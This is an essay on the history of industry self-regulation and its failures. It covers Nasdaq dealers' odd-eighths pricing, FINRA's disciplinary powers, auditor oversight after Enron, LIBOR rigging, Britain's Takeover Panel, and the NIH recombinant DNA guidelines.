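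Dealers had a strong reason to police each other. They usually filled their own customers' orders at the best price anyone was quoting, so a dealer who narrowed the spread reduced everyone's profit and attracted little extra business. They did not have this reason on Instinet, a private trading system whose anonymous quotes did not affect what the public paid. There, the same dealers quoted the same stocks in odd eighths almost as often as in even ones. The economics of the stocks therefore seems unlikely to explain why dealers avoided odd eighths in their public quotes.

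The Justice Department investigated separately and found no evidence of an express agreement among all the market makers. The SEC's findings were consistent with that, but the agency concluded that the convention harmed investors whether or not anyone had explicitly agreed to it.

The NASD had known about the convention for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the "ethic" against narrowing spreads and the telephone calls that enforced it. The committee left the matter to a traders' association, whose members profited from the convention. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to management and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price, but the NASD did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz's study became public in 1994, the NASD denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the study. One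 of its contracts with an outside economist let it stop publication by paying $1,000. The reason given in an internal memo was that poor results might bring bad publicity.

Market makers had a strong hold on the NASD's disciplinary process. They sat on the committees that both decided whether to bring cases and judged them. The NASD required dealers to honour the prices they quoted, but it brought few cases under this rule against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, which included the largest firms: two in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. It brought 13 in 1995, after it learned that the SEC was concerned. The NASD similarly neglected late trade reporting. From February to December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. Meanwhile, NASD staff put substantial effort into disciplining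 firms that used an automatic system for small orders, which the market makers disliked.

In August 1996 the SEC used powers it had gained in 1975 to censure the NASD. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and agreed that the dealers' committees would no longer decide whether to bring charges. Professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary hearings, although industry members would still make up most of each panel.

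The NASD had already moved regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries. It filed this split as a rule change on 10 April 1996, and the SEC issued its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) the next day.

The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. Its own staff had warned it in a 1963 study of over-the-counter trading, which described dealers who failed to honour quotes and blackballed others. Later in 1996 the SEC adopted rules that made it harder for dealers to keep spreads wide. Market makers had to show the public the better prices they offered on systems such as Instinet, and to display a customer's order if its price beat their own.

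Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found signs that market makers still quoted anticompetitively after these reforms. Dealers used odd-numbered price steps more often in anonymous quotes than in quotes under their own names, which suggests that they still feared retaliation.

### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA. A disciplinary case now usually starts before a FINRA hearing panel and can go to FINRA's appeal body, the National Adjudicatory Council. The losing firm can then ask the SEC to review the decision, and can challenge the SEC's ruling in a federal appeals court.

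The case against Alpine Securities, a brokerage, has moved through these stages slowly. In March 2022 a panel expelled the firm and ordered it to pay customers $2.3 million. Alpine had charged a $5,000 monthly account fee and taken customers' cash and securities to cover it, usually without their knowledge, according to *FINRA Extended Hearing Panel Expels Alpine Securities*. The Council upheld the expulsion three years later but delayed it until the SEC could review the case, as InvestmentNews reported in *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025). Alpine applied for that review on 7 April 2025. On 1 December the SEC was still extending the timetable for written arguments, according to its *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025). It had granted the first two extensions at Alpine's request.

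While Alpine's first appeal was pending, FINRA began a second, expedited case that could end in expulsion. It accused the firm of disobeying an order to stop breaking FINRA's rules. Firms have no right to appeal an expedited decision to the Council, and under the rules of the time an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine sued, relying partly on the private nondelegation doctrine.

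On 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction that barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) explains that the court considered expulsion an irreparable harm because it would shut Alpine out of the whole securities industry before the SEC could act. The court also thought expulsion without prior SEC review probably violated the nondelegation doctrine. But it let FINRA go ahead with the hearing, because defending itself there would not do Alpine the same harm.

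The court did not finally decide whether FINRA's enforcement powers are constitutional, or whether its officials exercise government power and must therefore be appointed and removable as the Constitution requires for federal officers. Judge Walker, dissenting in part, would have stopped the entire proceeding.

Alpine also asked the Supreme Court to halt the proceeding. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) described the organisation as a private corporation "carrying on a centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation". FINRA argued that the nondelegation doctrine does not apply to it because it is not part of the government, as A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers* reports. That argument would have been stronger in 1939, when brokers could choose not to join, than it is now that federal law requires membership. The Justice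 Department also opposed Alpine's petition, arguing only that this was the wrong case for deciding the question about federal officers. On 2 June 2025 the Court denied Alpine's petition without comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brokerage Rejected as Supreme Court Lets Finra Case Proceed* (2025).

On the same day, FINRA filed a rule change that extended the D.C. Circuit's remedy to other firms. In a notice published by the SEC (2025), FINRA proposed that an expulsion not take effect during the 30 days a firm has to seek SEC review. If the firm applies in time, the delay lasts until the SEC finishes its review. The change covers ordinary and expedited disciplinary cases, as well as cases where FINRA cancels a firm's membership. A firm that ignores the charges or skips FINRA's own appeal process gets no delay.

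FINRA classed the change as non-controversial, so it took effect on filing, and the SEC asked for public comments afterwards. The SEC would have had to approve a more contentious change before it took effect, and an opponent could then have challenged that approval in a federal appeals court.

For expulsions, the new rule largely restores the automatic delay that brokers lost in 1975. This protects a firm that FINRA has wrongly expelled, but it also lets a firm that has taken its customers' money remain a member during the review. Alpine's review had already lasted almost eight months by December 2025.

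FINRA's power over individuals has held up in court more recently. On 16 June 2026, the Sixth Circuit rejected an argument by Eric Smith, the founder of Consulting Services Support Corporation, that FINRA could not discipline him because he had never registered with it. But the court questioned whether such cases can go ahead without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). The Supreme Court had held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for securities fraud. If courts extended that ruling to FINRA, its panels could no longer impose fines for fraud on their own.

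## Auditors, the City of London and LIBOR: when the state takes over

After the odd-eighths scandal, the SEC censured the NASD but left it in charge of American brokers. Other private regulators have lost their independence after a failure. Congress took enforcement away from the auditing profession in 2002, and Britain took it away from its investment firms and later from the banks that set LIBOR, once the world's most widely used benchmark interest rate. Britain's Takeover Panel, which polices company takeovers, gained statutory powers and still writes its own rules.

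### Auditors before and after Enron

An auditor checks a company's accounts and tells investors whether they can rely on them, although the company pays the auditor. By 2002 the American profession's rules already had legal force, because the SEC accepted a public company's accounts only if the auditor had followed "generally accepted auditing standards" written by the AICPA, the accountants' professional association. But the profession largely checked for itself whether audit firms followed them.

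This checking began in 1977, after congressional inquiries into a series of corporate failures raised the prospect of federal regulation. The AICPA set up a section for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, each member had another accounting firm review its quality controls. A Public Oversight Board, drawn mostly from outside the profession, monitored these peer reviews, but it could not punish anyone and depended on the section's dues for funding. The SEC wanted special reviews of whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, but in May 2000 the section refused to pay for them.

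Enron, an energy trader that had overstated its profits for years, went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, so it had a lot to lose by quarrelling with the client. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, conducted by Deloitte. The SEC's chairman then proposed a new private body to discipline auditors. The Public Oversight Board, which he had not consulted, voted to dissolve itself.

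The House of Representatives passed a reform bill on 24 April 2002 and the Senate passed a stricter one on 15 July, according to *Auditing and Its Regulators* (Lyke, 2003). Between the two votes, the telephone company WorldCom admitted hiding $3.8 billion of expenses. The final law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, mostly followed the Senate's version.

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Accounting firms must register with it before auditing public companies, and it can inspect, fine or bar them. It is legally a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Only two of the members may be accountants. Public companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so the audit firms can't cut off its money.

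In an April 2003 release, reprinted in AICPA (2004), the new board began by adopting the profession's auditing standards as they stood on 16 April that year. It also adopted the AICPA's standards on quality control and parts of its ethics code, but left out the duties to belong to the AICPA, pay dues to its section and undergo peer review. Auditors who had followed the standards could therefore keep working in the same way, but a different body now enforced the standards.

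Congress had exempted these interim standards from the usual rulemaking procedure, much as it had exempted OSHA's first rules. The SEC dealt with them in a single order dated 25 April (SEC, 2003). The board promised to review each standard and then keep, change or repeal it. The board needed the AICPA's consent to put the text on its website (PCAOB, *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site*), because the profession still owned the copyright in rules that auditors now had to obey by law.

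Some of the "interim" text has stayed in force for more than two decades. The board's own quality-control standard, QC 1000, replaces the inherited one on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

Public inspectors have been much harsher than peer reviewers, who passed Andersen, and they regularly find problems at the largest firms. In 2024 they found serious deficiencies in about 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% in 2023. They deliberately pick some of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

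The board's position had weakened by 2026. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision on procedural grounds. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new board members, including a chairman who is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026) reports that the board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and that its chairman's pay fell by 52%. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) described the cuts as an initial step in returning the board to its core mission.

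In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). But it has not abandoned enforcement. In November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). The number of cases those units bring will be better evidence of the board's commitment to enforcement than the reorganisation is. Sarbanes-Oxley protected the board from the firms it inspects, but the board's strength now depends on who runs the SEC.

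### The City's two-tier system

Britain's Financial Services Act 1986 set up a system much like the American one for brokers. Running an investment business without authorisation became a crime, and most firms got authorised by joining one of five SROs, each covering part of the industry, such as stockbroking or fund management. The Securities and Investments Board, a private company to which the government had transferred statutory powers, oversaw the SROs. At first, an SRO's rules had to protect investors at least as well as the Board's own. Parliament relaxed that test in 1989 after firms complained that the rulebooks were too long.

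The worst failure under this system concerned pensions. From 1988, employees could leave their employer's pension scheme and buy a personal pension instead. Salespeople working on commission persuaded hundreds of thousands of people to switch, including miners, nurses and teachers. Many gave up a guaranteed pension and their employer's contributions for a product with high charges and no guarantee. The SROs for insurers and financial advisers were supposed to police these sales, but a customer might not notice the loss until retirement, decades later. In 1994 the Board ordered a review of past sales, and firms eventually paid more than £11 billion in compensation.

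Two bank failures also discredited British financial regulation, but the SROs were not mainly to blame for either. The Bank of England, a public body, supervised banks. In July 1991 it closed BCCI, an international bank that had hidden huge losses through fraud, and an official inquiry criticised the Bank of England for not acting sooner. Barings collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million on trades he had concealed. The Bank of England oversaw the Barings group and an SRO oversaw its securities business in London, but neither understood what was happening in Singapore.

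The bank failures were therefore a reason to have a single regulator, and the pensions scandal was a reason to make it public. The government that took office in May 1997 wanted to do both. It renamed the Securities and Investments Board the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in June 1998. The FSA then replaced the SROs under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which took full effect in December 2001. Many of the SROs' staff moved to the FSA, and the industry still paid for it, but firms no longer belonged to the body that disciplined them.

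Public control did not guarantee good supervision. The FSA failed to challenge the risky funding of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, before customers queued to withdraw their money in 2007. In 2013 Parliament split the FSA in two, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over regulating how firms treat customers and markets.

### How banks set LIBOR, and how they rigged it

The 2000 Act also did not make setting LIBOR (the London Inter-bank Offered Rate) a regulated activity, so the FSA had no specific rules for it. A trade association, the British Bankers' Association (BBA), ran the benchmark. Each working day, it asked a panel of banks what rate each could borrow at from other banks just before 11 a.m. An agent ranked the answers, discarded the highest and lowest quarters, and published the average of the rest. A company might pay, for example, LIBOR plus 2% on a loan. HM Treasury's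 *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts with a face value of at least $300 trillion used the rate.

Banks often had no actual loan to report, so their staff had to estimate. During the financial crisis, some banks understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. Others adjusted their estimates to benefit their traders, whose contracts paid out according to LIBOR.

The UK Supreme Court's judgment on two traders' appeals, Leggatt (2025), in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo*, describes an example from November 2005. A Deutsche Bank manager in New York told a colleague in London that his traders would prefer a higher one-month dollar rate, because they were due to receive payments based on it on about $15 billion. The colleague submitted 4.295% instead of 4.29%. After the highest and lowest answers had gone, eight remained, and the other seven were all 4.29%. The average was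 therefore:

(7 × 4.29 + 4.295) ÷ 8 = 4.290625

The published rate rose from 4.29% to 4.29063%. On $15 billion for one month, the difference is worth about $7,800. That is very little for a large bank, but LIBOR came out every working day, and the other parties to the contracts lost what the bank gained.

Discarding the extreme answers gave less protection than it seemed to, because a discarded false answer could still move the average by changing which of the other banks' answers counted. In the invented example below, one of eight banks submits 4.40% instead of its honest estimate of 4.29%. The four answers that count are in bold.

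| | Answers, from lowest to highest (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4.27, 4.28, **4.29, 4.30, 4.31, 4.32**, 4.33, 4.34 | 4.305 |
| One false | 4.27, 4.28, **4.30, 4.31, 4.32, 4.33**, 4.34, 4.40 | 4.315 |

The false answer is discarded, but LIBOR still rises by a hundredth of a percentage point. Two banks acting together could move it further.

A BBA committee was supposed to catch this. Banks that submitted rates helped oversee the process, the committee's membership was secret, and it published nothing about suspicious submissions or any action it took. The banks' internal checks were no better. At Barclays, staff raised concerns about LIBOR with the compliance department three times without effect, and the bank had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009.

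In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because the bank settled early, and American authorities fined it $360 million. The FSA had to rely on its general principles for regulated firms, such as the duty to observe proper standards of market conduct. Larger penalties followed for other banks, including about $1.5 billion for UBS in 2012 and $2.5 billion for Deutsche Bank in 2015.

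### The Wheatley Review and what followed

The government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to propose reforms. When he reported in September 2012, the Treasury minister Greg Clark said that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed", according to the government's announcement, *Independent review into LIBOR published*. Almost everyone who responded to Wheatley's consultation accepted his account of what had gone wrong, and most favoured making rate submission a regulated activity.

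Wheatley recommended regulating both the banks that submitted rates and the body that compiled them, and making manipulation of LIBOR a specific crime. He also wanted the BBA to hand the benchmark to a new administrator and the banks to support their answers with records of real transactions. But he kept LIBOR, because replacing it quickly could have caused disputes over contracts worth trillions of dollars. He also left the wording of the question to the market, so the state took over enforcement but kept the private text, as it had with the auditors.

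The government accepted the recommendations, and the new regime began in April 2013. A subsidiary of the exchange operator ICE took over LIBOR from the BBA in 2014, and a European Union regulation extended similar controls to other benchmarks.

Regulation could make the banks' submissions more honest, but it couldn't revive the lending market they were meant to describe. Banks had largely stopped making each other unsecured loans lasting several months, so submitters had few real transactions to base their rates on. By 2017 British regulators doubted that LIBOR could last. The FCA oversaw a gradual closure and required some rates to be published using a substitute formula so that old contracts could still work. The last LIBOR rates appeared on 30 September 2024.

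The new criminal offence did not cover earlier conduct, so the Serious Fraud Office charged traders with conspiracy to defraud, an older and more general crime. The trials depended partly on what the BBA's question meant. Tom Hayes, who had traded for UBS and Citigroup, admitted asking for rates that helped his positions, but said he had asked only for figures within the range a submitter could honestly choose. The judge told the jury that a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine. Hayes received 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11.

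In July 2025 the Supreme Court quashed his conviction and that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. Leggatt held that the BBA had asked for an opinion, so a submission was false only if the submitter did not really hold that opinion, and this was for the jury to decide. He added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted both men. By 9 October 2026 the courts had quashed eight of the nine British convictions, according to updates to the Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025). The ninth man had pleaded guilty.

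I think the loose private wording was partly to blame. The BBA's definition required an estimate and did not mention trading positions. Bankers might have understood that they should ignore those positions, but a criminal court needs a clearer rule before it sends someone to prison for breaking it.

### Why the Takeover Panel survived

The Takeover Panel dates from 1968, when the Bank of England and the City's main institutions wanted to stop bidders from giving some shareholders better terms than others. The Panel enforces the City Code on Takeovers and Mergers. For example, anyone who acquires 30% of a company's votes must normally offer to buy out all the other shareholders.

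For 38 years the Panel had no statutory powers. It could censure an offender publicly, and City firms would refuse to work for someone who defied it, a sanction known as cold-shouldering. After the brewer Guinness broke the Code during its 1986 bid for the whisky company Distillers, these sanctions were enough to make it pay former Distillers shareholders about £85 million. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that courts could review the Panel's decisions even though it was a private body, but would normally avoid interrupting a bid in progress.

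The Panel's statutory powers came from a European directive on takeovers, which required each member state to have a supervisor backed by law. Since 2006 the Panel has been able to demand documents, order compensation and ask a court to enforce its rulings. It still writes the Code, and financial and business associations still nominate many of its members. To discourage lawsuits during bids, Parliament provided that breaking the Code does not in itself give anyone a right to sue for breach of statutory duty.

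The new powers helped the Panel deal with people who refused to follow its rulings. It ruled that Dave King, a businessman based in South Africa, had to bid for the rest of the company that owns Rangers, the Scottish football club. He refused, and in 2017 a Scottish court ordered him to comply. Cold-shouldering alone might not have worked on someone who needed little from the City.

The Panel kept its role partly because its members have opposing interests. A bank that advises a bidder this year may defend a target next year, and the Panel also includes representatives of large shareholders, so few members gain from rules that always favour one side. LIBOR's oversight lacked this balance because the banks ran it and borrowers and investors had no say. Audit firms reviewed one another, so each had a reason to be lenient, knowing that it would be reviewed too.

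Breaches of the Takeover Code are also easier to spot. A target company has expensive lawyers watching everything the bidder does, and they can complain to the Panel within hours. Nobody outside Deutsche Bank could have noticed that its submission was 0.005 of a percentage point too high, and a nurse with a bad pension might not have found out for 30 years.

But the Panel may also have survived because its mistakes rarely hurt the general public. Takeover disputes mostly concern shareholders, many of them large institutions, so politicians had less reason to intervene than they did after the pensions scandal. When a takeover did anger the public, the Panel came under pressure too. While bidding for Cadbury, the American food company Kraft said it expected to keep a chocolate factory near Bristol open. Within days of buying Cadbury in 2010, it announced that the factory would close. The Panel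 could only criticise Kraft publicly. It tightened the Code in 2011, and since 2015 bidders have had to keep any formal undertakings they make about jobs or factories. The Panel can go to court if they do not.

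## Recombinant DNA: guidelines that never became a federal statute

Parliament eventually gave Britain's Takeover Panel statutory powers. The American rules on recombinant DNA also began as a private agreement, but after fifty years Congress has not made them law. They bind most laboratories only as a condition of funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much of the country's medical research.

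### A voluntary pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources, such as a toad and a bacterium. This became much easier in the early 1970s, when researchers in California found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA at one sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Two pieces cut with the enzyme will stick together, whatever species they came from. A scientist can cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, insert a gene from another organism and put the ring back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the new gene along with its own. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

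The choice of *E. coli* caused the first alarm about recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object that tumour-virus genes might end up in a bacterium that grows in people's intestines. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

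Two years later, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire learned that EcoRI could splice DNA from almost any two sources. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy appointed Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines.

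The request had no legal force, but scientists stopped the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in 1975.

### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

The pause lasted until a conference held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Berg drew up the final invitation list of about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended.

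The scientists disagreed about how strict to be. A panel on plasmids proposed a long, cautious classification of experiments, while all but one member of a panel on viruses signed a single page of recommendations. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had helped launch the pause but now wanted to end it without the plasmid panel's proposed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for a different safeguard, weakening the bacteria and viruses so that they could not survive if they escaped.

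On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. According to Fredrickson, the panel made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started. Fear of direct regulation had also helped persuade stockbrokers to accept self-regulation in the 1930s.

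The organisers spent that night writing a statement saying that most work should resume with safeguards but some experiments should still wait. When Berg called for a vote just before lunch the next day, only four or five people opposed it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, complained that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording. A day later, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

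The committee then took until December 1975 to agree on detailed guidelines. Fredrickson recalls in a second account that its members were dismayed when he insisted on a public hearing (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). After the hearing, NIH changed some "shoulds" in the draft to "shalls", much as OSHA had done with its consensus standards.

NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976, before it had completed the environmental impact statement that critics said the law required. Fredrickson thought waiting was too risky. Scientists' commitment to the voluntary agreement made at Asilomar was weakening after only 16 months, and some towns were threatening to ban the research or write their own rules.

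### How the Guidelines classified an experiment

The Guidelines prohibited some experiments outright. For example, nobody could use DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms, transfer the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or deliberately release a recombinant organism into the environment. For all other experiments, the Guidelines set two kinds of containment. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, explained them to state legislators in *Testimony/California State Legislature* (1977).

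Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. It had four levels:

- P1 meant standard good practice for handling microbes.
- P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and laboratories kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed in and not out. P3 was the stricter of the two.
- P4 required an isolated facility designed for maximum containment.

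Biological containment relied on organisms that would die if they got out. For work in *E. coli*, it had three levels:

- EK1 was an ordinary laboratory strain called K-12, which does not normally settle in the human gut.
- EK2 was a version that scientists had weakened further. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than one in 100 million of the plasmids or viruses carrying the foreign DNA would survive outside special laboratory conditions.
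- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 nobody had submitted one for approval.

Suppose a scientist wanted to use polyoma, a mouse virus, to carry a foreign gene into animal cells growing in a dish. The experiment was allowed. Polyoma causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, but the prohibition covered only tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as a moderate risk, and it rated polyoma as low. The EK scale did not apply because the host was not *E. coli*. The cells could hardly survive outside the laboratory, but the virus might, so the scientist had to use a defective version, comparable to an EK2 system. The work also had to take place at P3 or P4, depending on the foreign gene.

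The same experiment with SV40 required stricter physical containment because SV40 can infect people. Millions had received SV40 in contaminated polio vaccine in the 1950s, but Singer said there was no sign that it had harmed them. The containment levels reflected how little scientists knew, and Singer stressed that nobody had yet shown that recombinant DNA could produce a hazardous organism.

### Who could ignore the Guidelines

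A scientist who wanted an NIH grant had to estimate the hazards, describe the containment and agree in writing to follow the Guidelines. The university had to set up a biohazards committee to check the laboratory. NIH was not a regulator, so its only penalty for breaking the Guidelines was cancelling the grant.

Other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded. Singer told the California legislators that only voluntary arrangements covered work funded by companies, private donors, or state and local governments. A drug company could therefore legally carry out an experiment that the Guidelines prohibited.

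Even among grant-holders, NIH depended on researchers to report themselves. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again, but NIH found out only when a reporter from *Science* called. At Harvard, NIH learned from a local citizen that a researcher might be working without adequate containment. Investigators concluded that he had essentially followed the Guidelines, although he lacked NIH's approval.

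Losing grants could still be a serious penalty for researchers who broke the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. It had no similar power over companies that financed their own research, though some companies, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, voluntarily submitted their plans to NIH's committee.

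### What a "simple" extension required

By 1977 almost everyone involved wanted to close this gap. A federal interagency committee had examined the powers of existing regulators, including OSHA and the Food and Drug Administration, and concluded that covering all research would require a new statute. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978.

In an early 1978 memo, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, House health subcommittee staff member Burke Zimmerman described one of the last attempts to pass a federal law. He wrote that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists agreed that the Guidelines were sound and should apply to everybody. None of the earlier bills had proposed different safety standards. He therefore helped draft a two-year interim bill that would apply the existing rules on containment and prohibited experiments to all public and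 private work.

Some people wanted Congress simply to extend the Guidelines in a sentence or two. Zimmerman replied that there was "no such thing as a 'simple' extension". The part of the Guidelines that assigned responsibilities was written around grant applications, so it made no sense for a company that never applied for a grant. The bill had to replace that part with legal mechanisms.

The bill defined recombinant DNA broadly and left NIH to exempt safe experiments in the Guidelines. A narrow definition would have let states and cities regulate whatever it left out, whereas an exemption in the Guidelines would still block local rules. The bill did not cite NIH's own definition, because NIH could then have changed the statute's reach whenever it liked.

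The bill also gave the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), whose department included NIH, the power to inspect laboratories, including those owned by companies. He could delegate most of the inspection work to local biosafety committees. If he found violations, he could suspend the department's grants, impose a civil penalty of $5,000 or ask a court to order the work stopped. The civil penalty was meant for companies because they had no grants to lose.

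The rules also had to change as the science did. Major revisions would need a formal regulation and public comment. But if the Secretary determined that an activity posed no significant risk, he could exempt it by a simple order, without preparing an environmental impact statement each time.

Finally, Congress had to decide how far the bill would pre-empt state and local rules. Under the draft, a city could keep a stricter rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. Zimmerman predicted that this clause would cause the most trouble and might not survive unchanged. University administrators were lobbying for strong pre-emption, and environmental groups against it.

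Fredrickson endorsed the bill, but neither it nor any of the others became law.

### Why Congress passed nothing

One explanation for the lack of a federal statute is that the work came to seem less dangerous. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists helped persuade molecular biologists that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Sullivan noted the irony in *Legislative the Laboratories* that a bill was advancing just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm became convinced the work was safe.

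This evidence made legislation less urgent, but it can't be the whole explanation. Zimmerman wrote his memo after Falmouth, when NIH and the White House still wanted the Guidelines to cover industry. Critics also doubted the evidence. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, said NIH was relaxing its rules without scientific criteria and had no programme to measure the risks.

The second explanation is lobbying by scientists. They lobbied hardest against Edward Kennedy's Senate bill, his rewrite of the government's own proposal. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes the federal commission the bill would have created, which would license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day. Most of its 11 members would not have been biologists. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports the microbiologist Harlyn Halvorson's objection that the bill also gave lay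 people too much authority on the local committees that would approve experiments.

But much of the lobbying supported a bill. Harvard wanted a federal law to escape regulation by the city of Cambridge, which had stopped some of its experiments for months. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. In *Playing to Win*, Chira quotes a congressional aide who called the House bill of 1978 "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

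Zimmerman put much of the blame on Congress. The 1977 bills contained so much administrative detail that members proposed many amendments, and the bills stalled in committee. He also thought that many scientists had misunderstood administrative law. That may be true, but he had worked on the legislation and so had a reason to favor this explanation. Scientists could have understood the proposed $10,000 fines and licensing commission and still objected to them.

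The dispute over local rules best explains why the House and Senate could not agree. Stanford's genetics department had raised the issue early, telling Kennedy in a letter that without federal pre-emption every town would reopen the debate about what was safe (Stanford University School of Medicine, 1977). Kennedy nevertheless supported the right of local governments to set stricter rules. The House bill restricted that right, and Harvard had dropped its support for an earlier version when an amendment weakened the pre-emption clause.

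By June 1978 the House bill had passed out of committee, but the Senate bill was stuck. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that aides said the Senate bill would probably fail without some form of pre-emption and that Kennedy was losing interest. The White House was looking for a compromise, though one official said of Cambridge that "we'd hate to override the work of the community".

Disputes like this often end in a compromise if enough people fear the consequences of not reaching one. In 1978 fewer and fewer people had that fear, so the new evidence probably mattered most because it made deadlock tolerable.

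NIH further reduced the pressure for legislation with revised Guidelines that took effect on 2 January 1979, exempting many experiments and lowering containment for others. The HEW Secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency to use their existing powers over private research. Fredrickson welcomed this as an alternative to a new law, but admitted that NIH still had limited ability to protect companies' trade secrets. A company that volunteered its plans therefore took a commercial risk.

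### The law that Cambridge passed

While Congress debated, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines law. Harvard planned to renovate a laboratory for research at a higher level of containment, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. It opened on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued the Guidelines. Residents carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research, which it later extended.

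The council also appointed a review board of residents. Its seven members included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a company that made typewriter ribbons. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The board agreed unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

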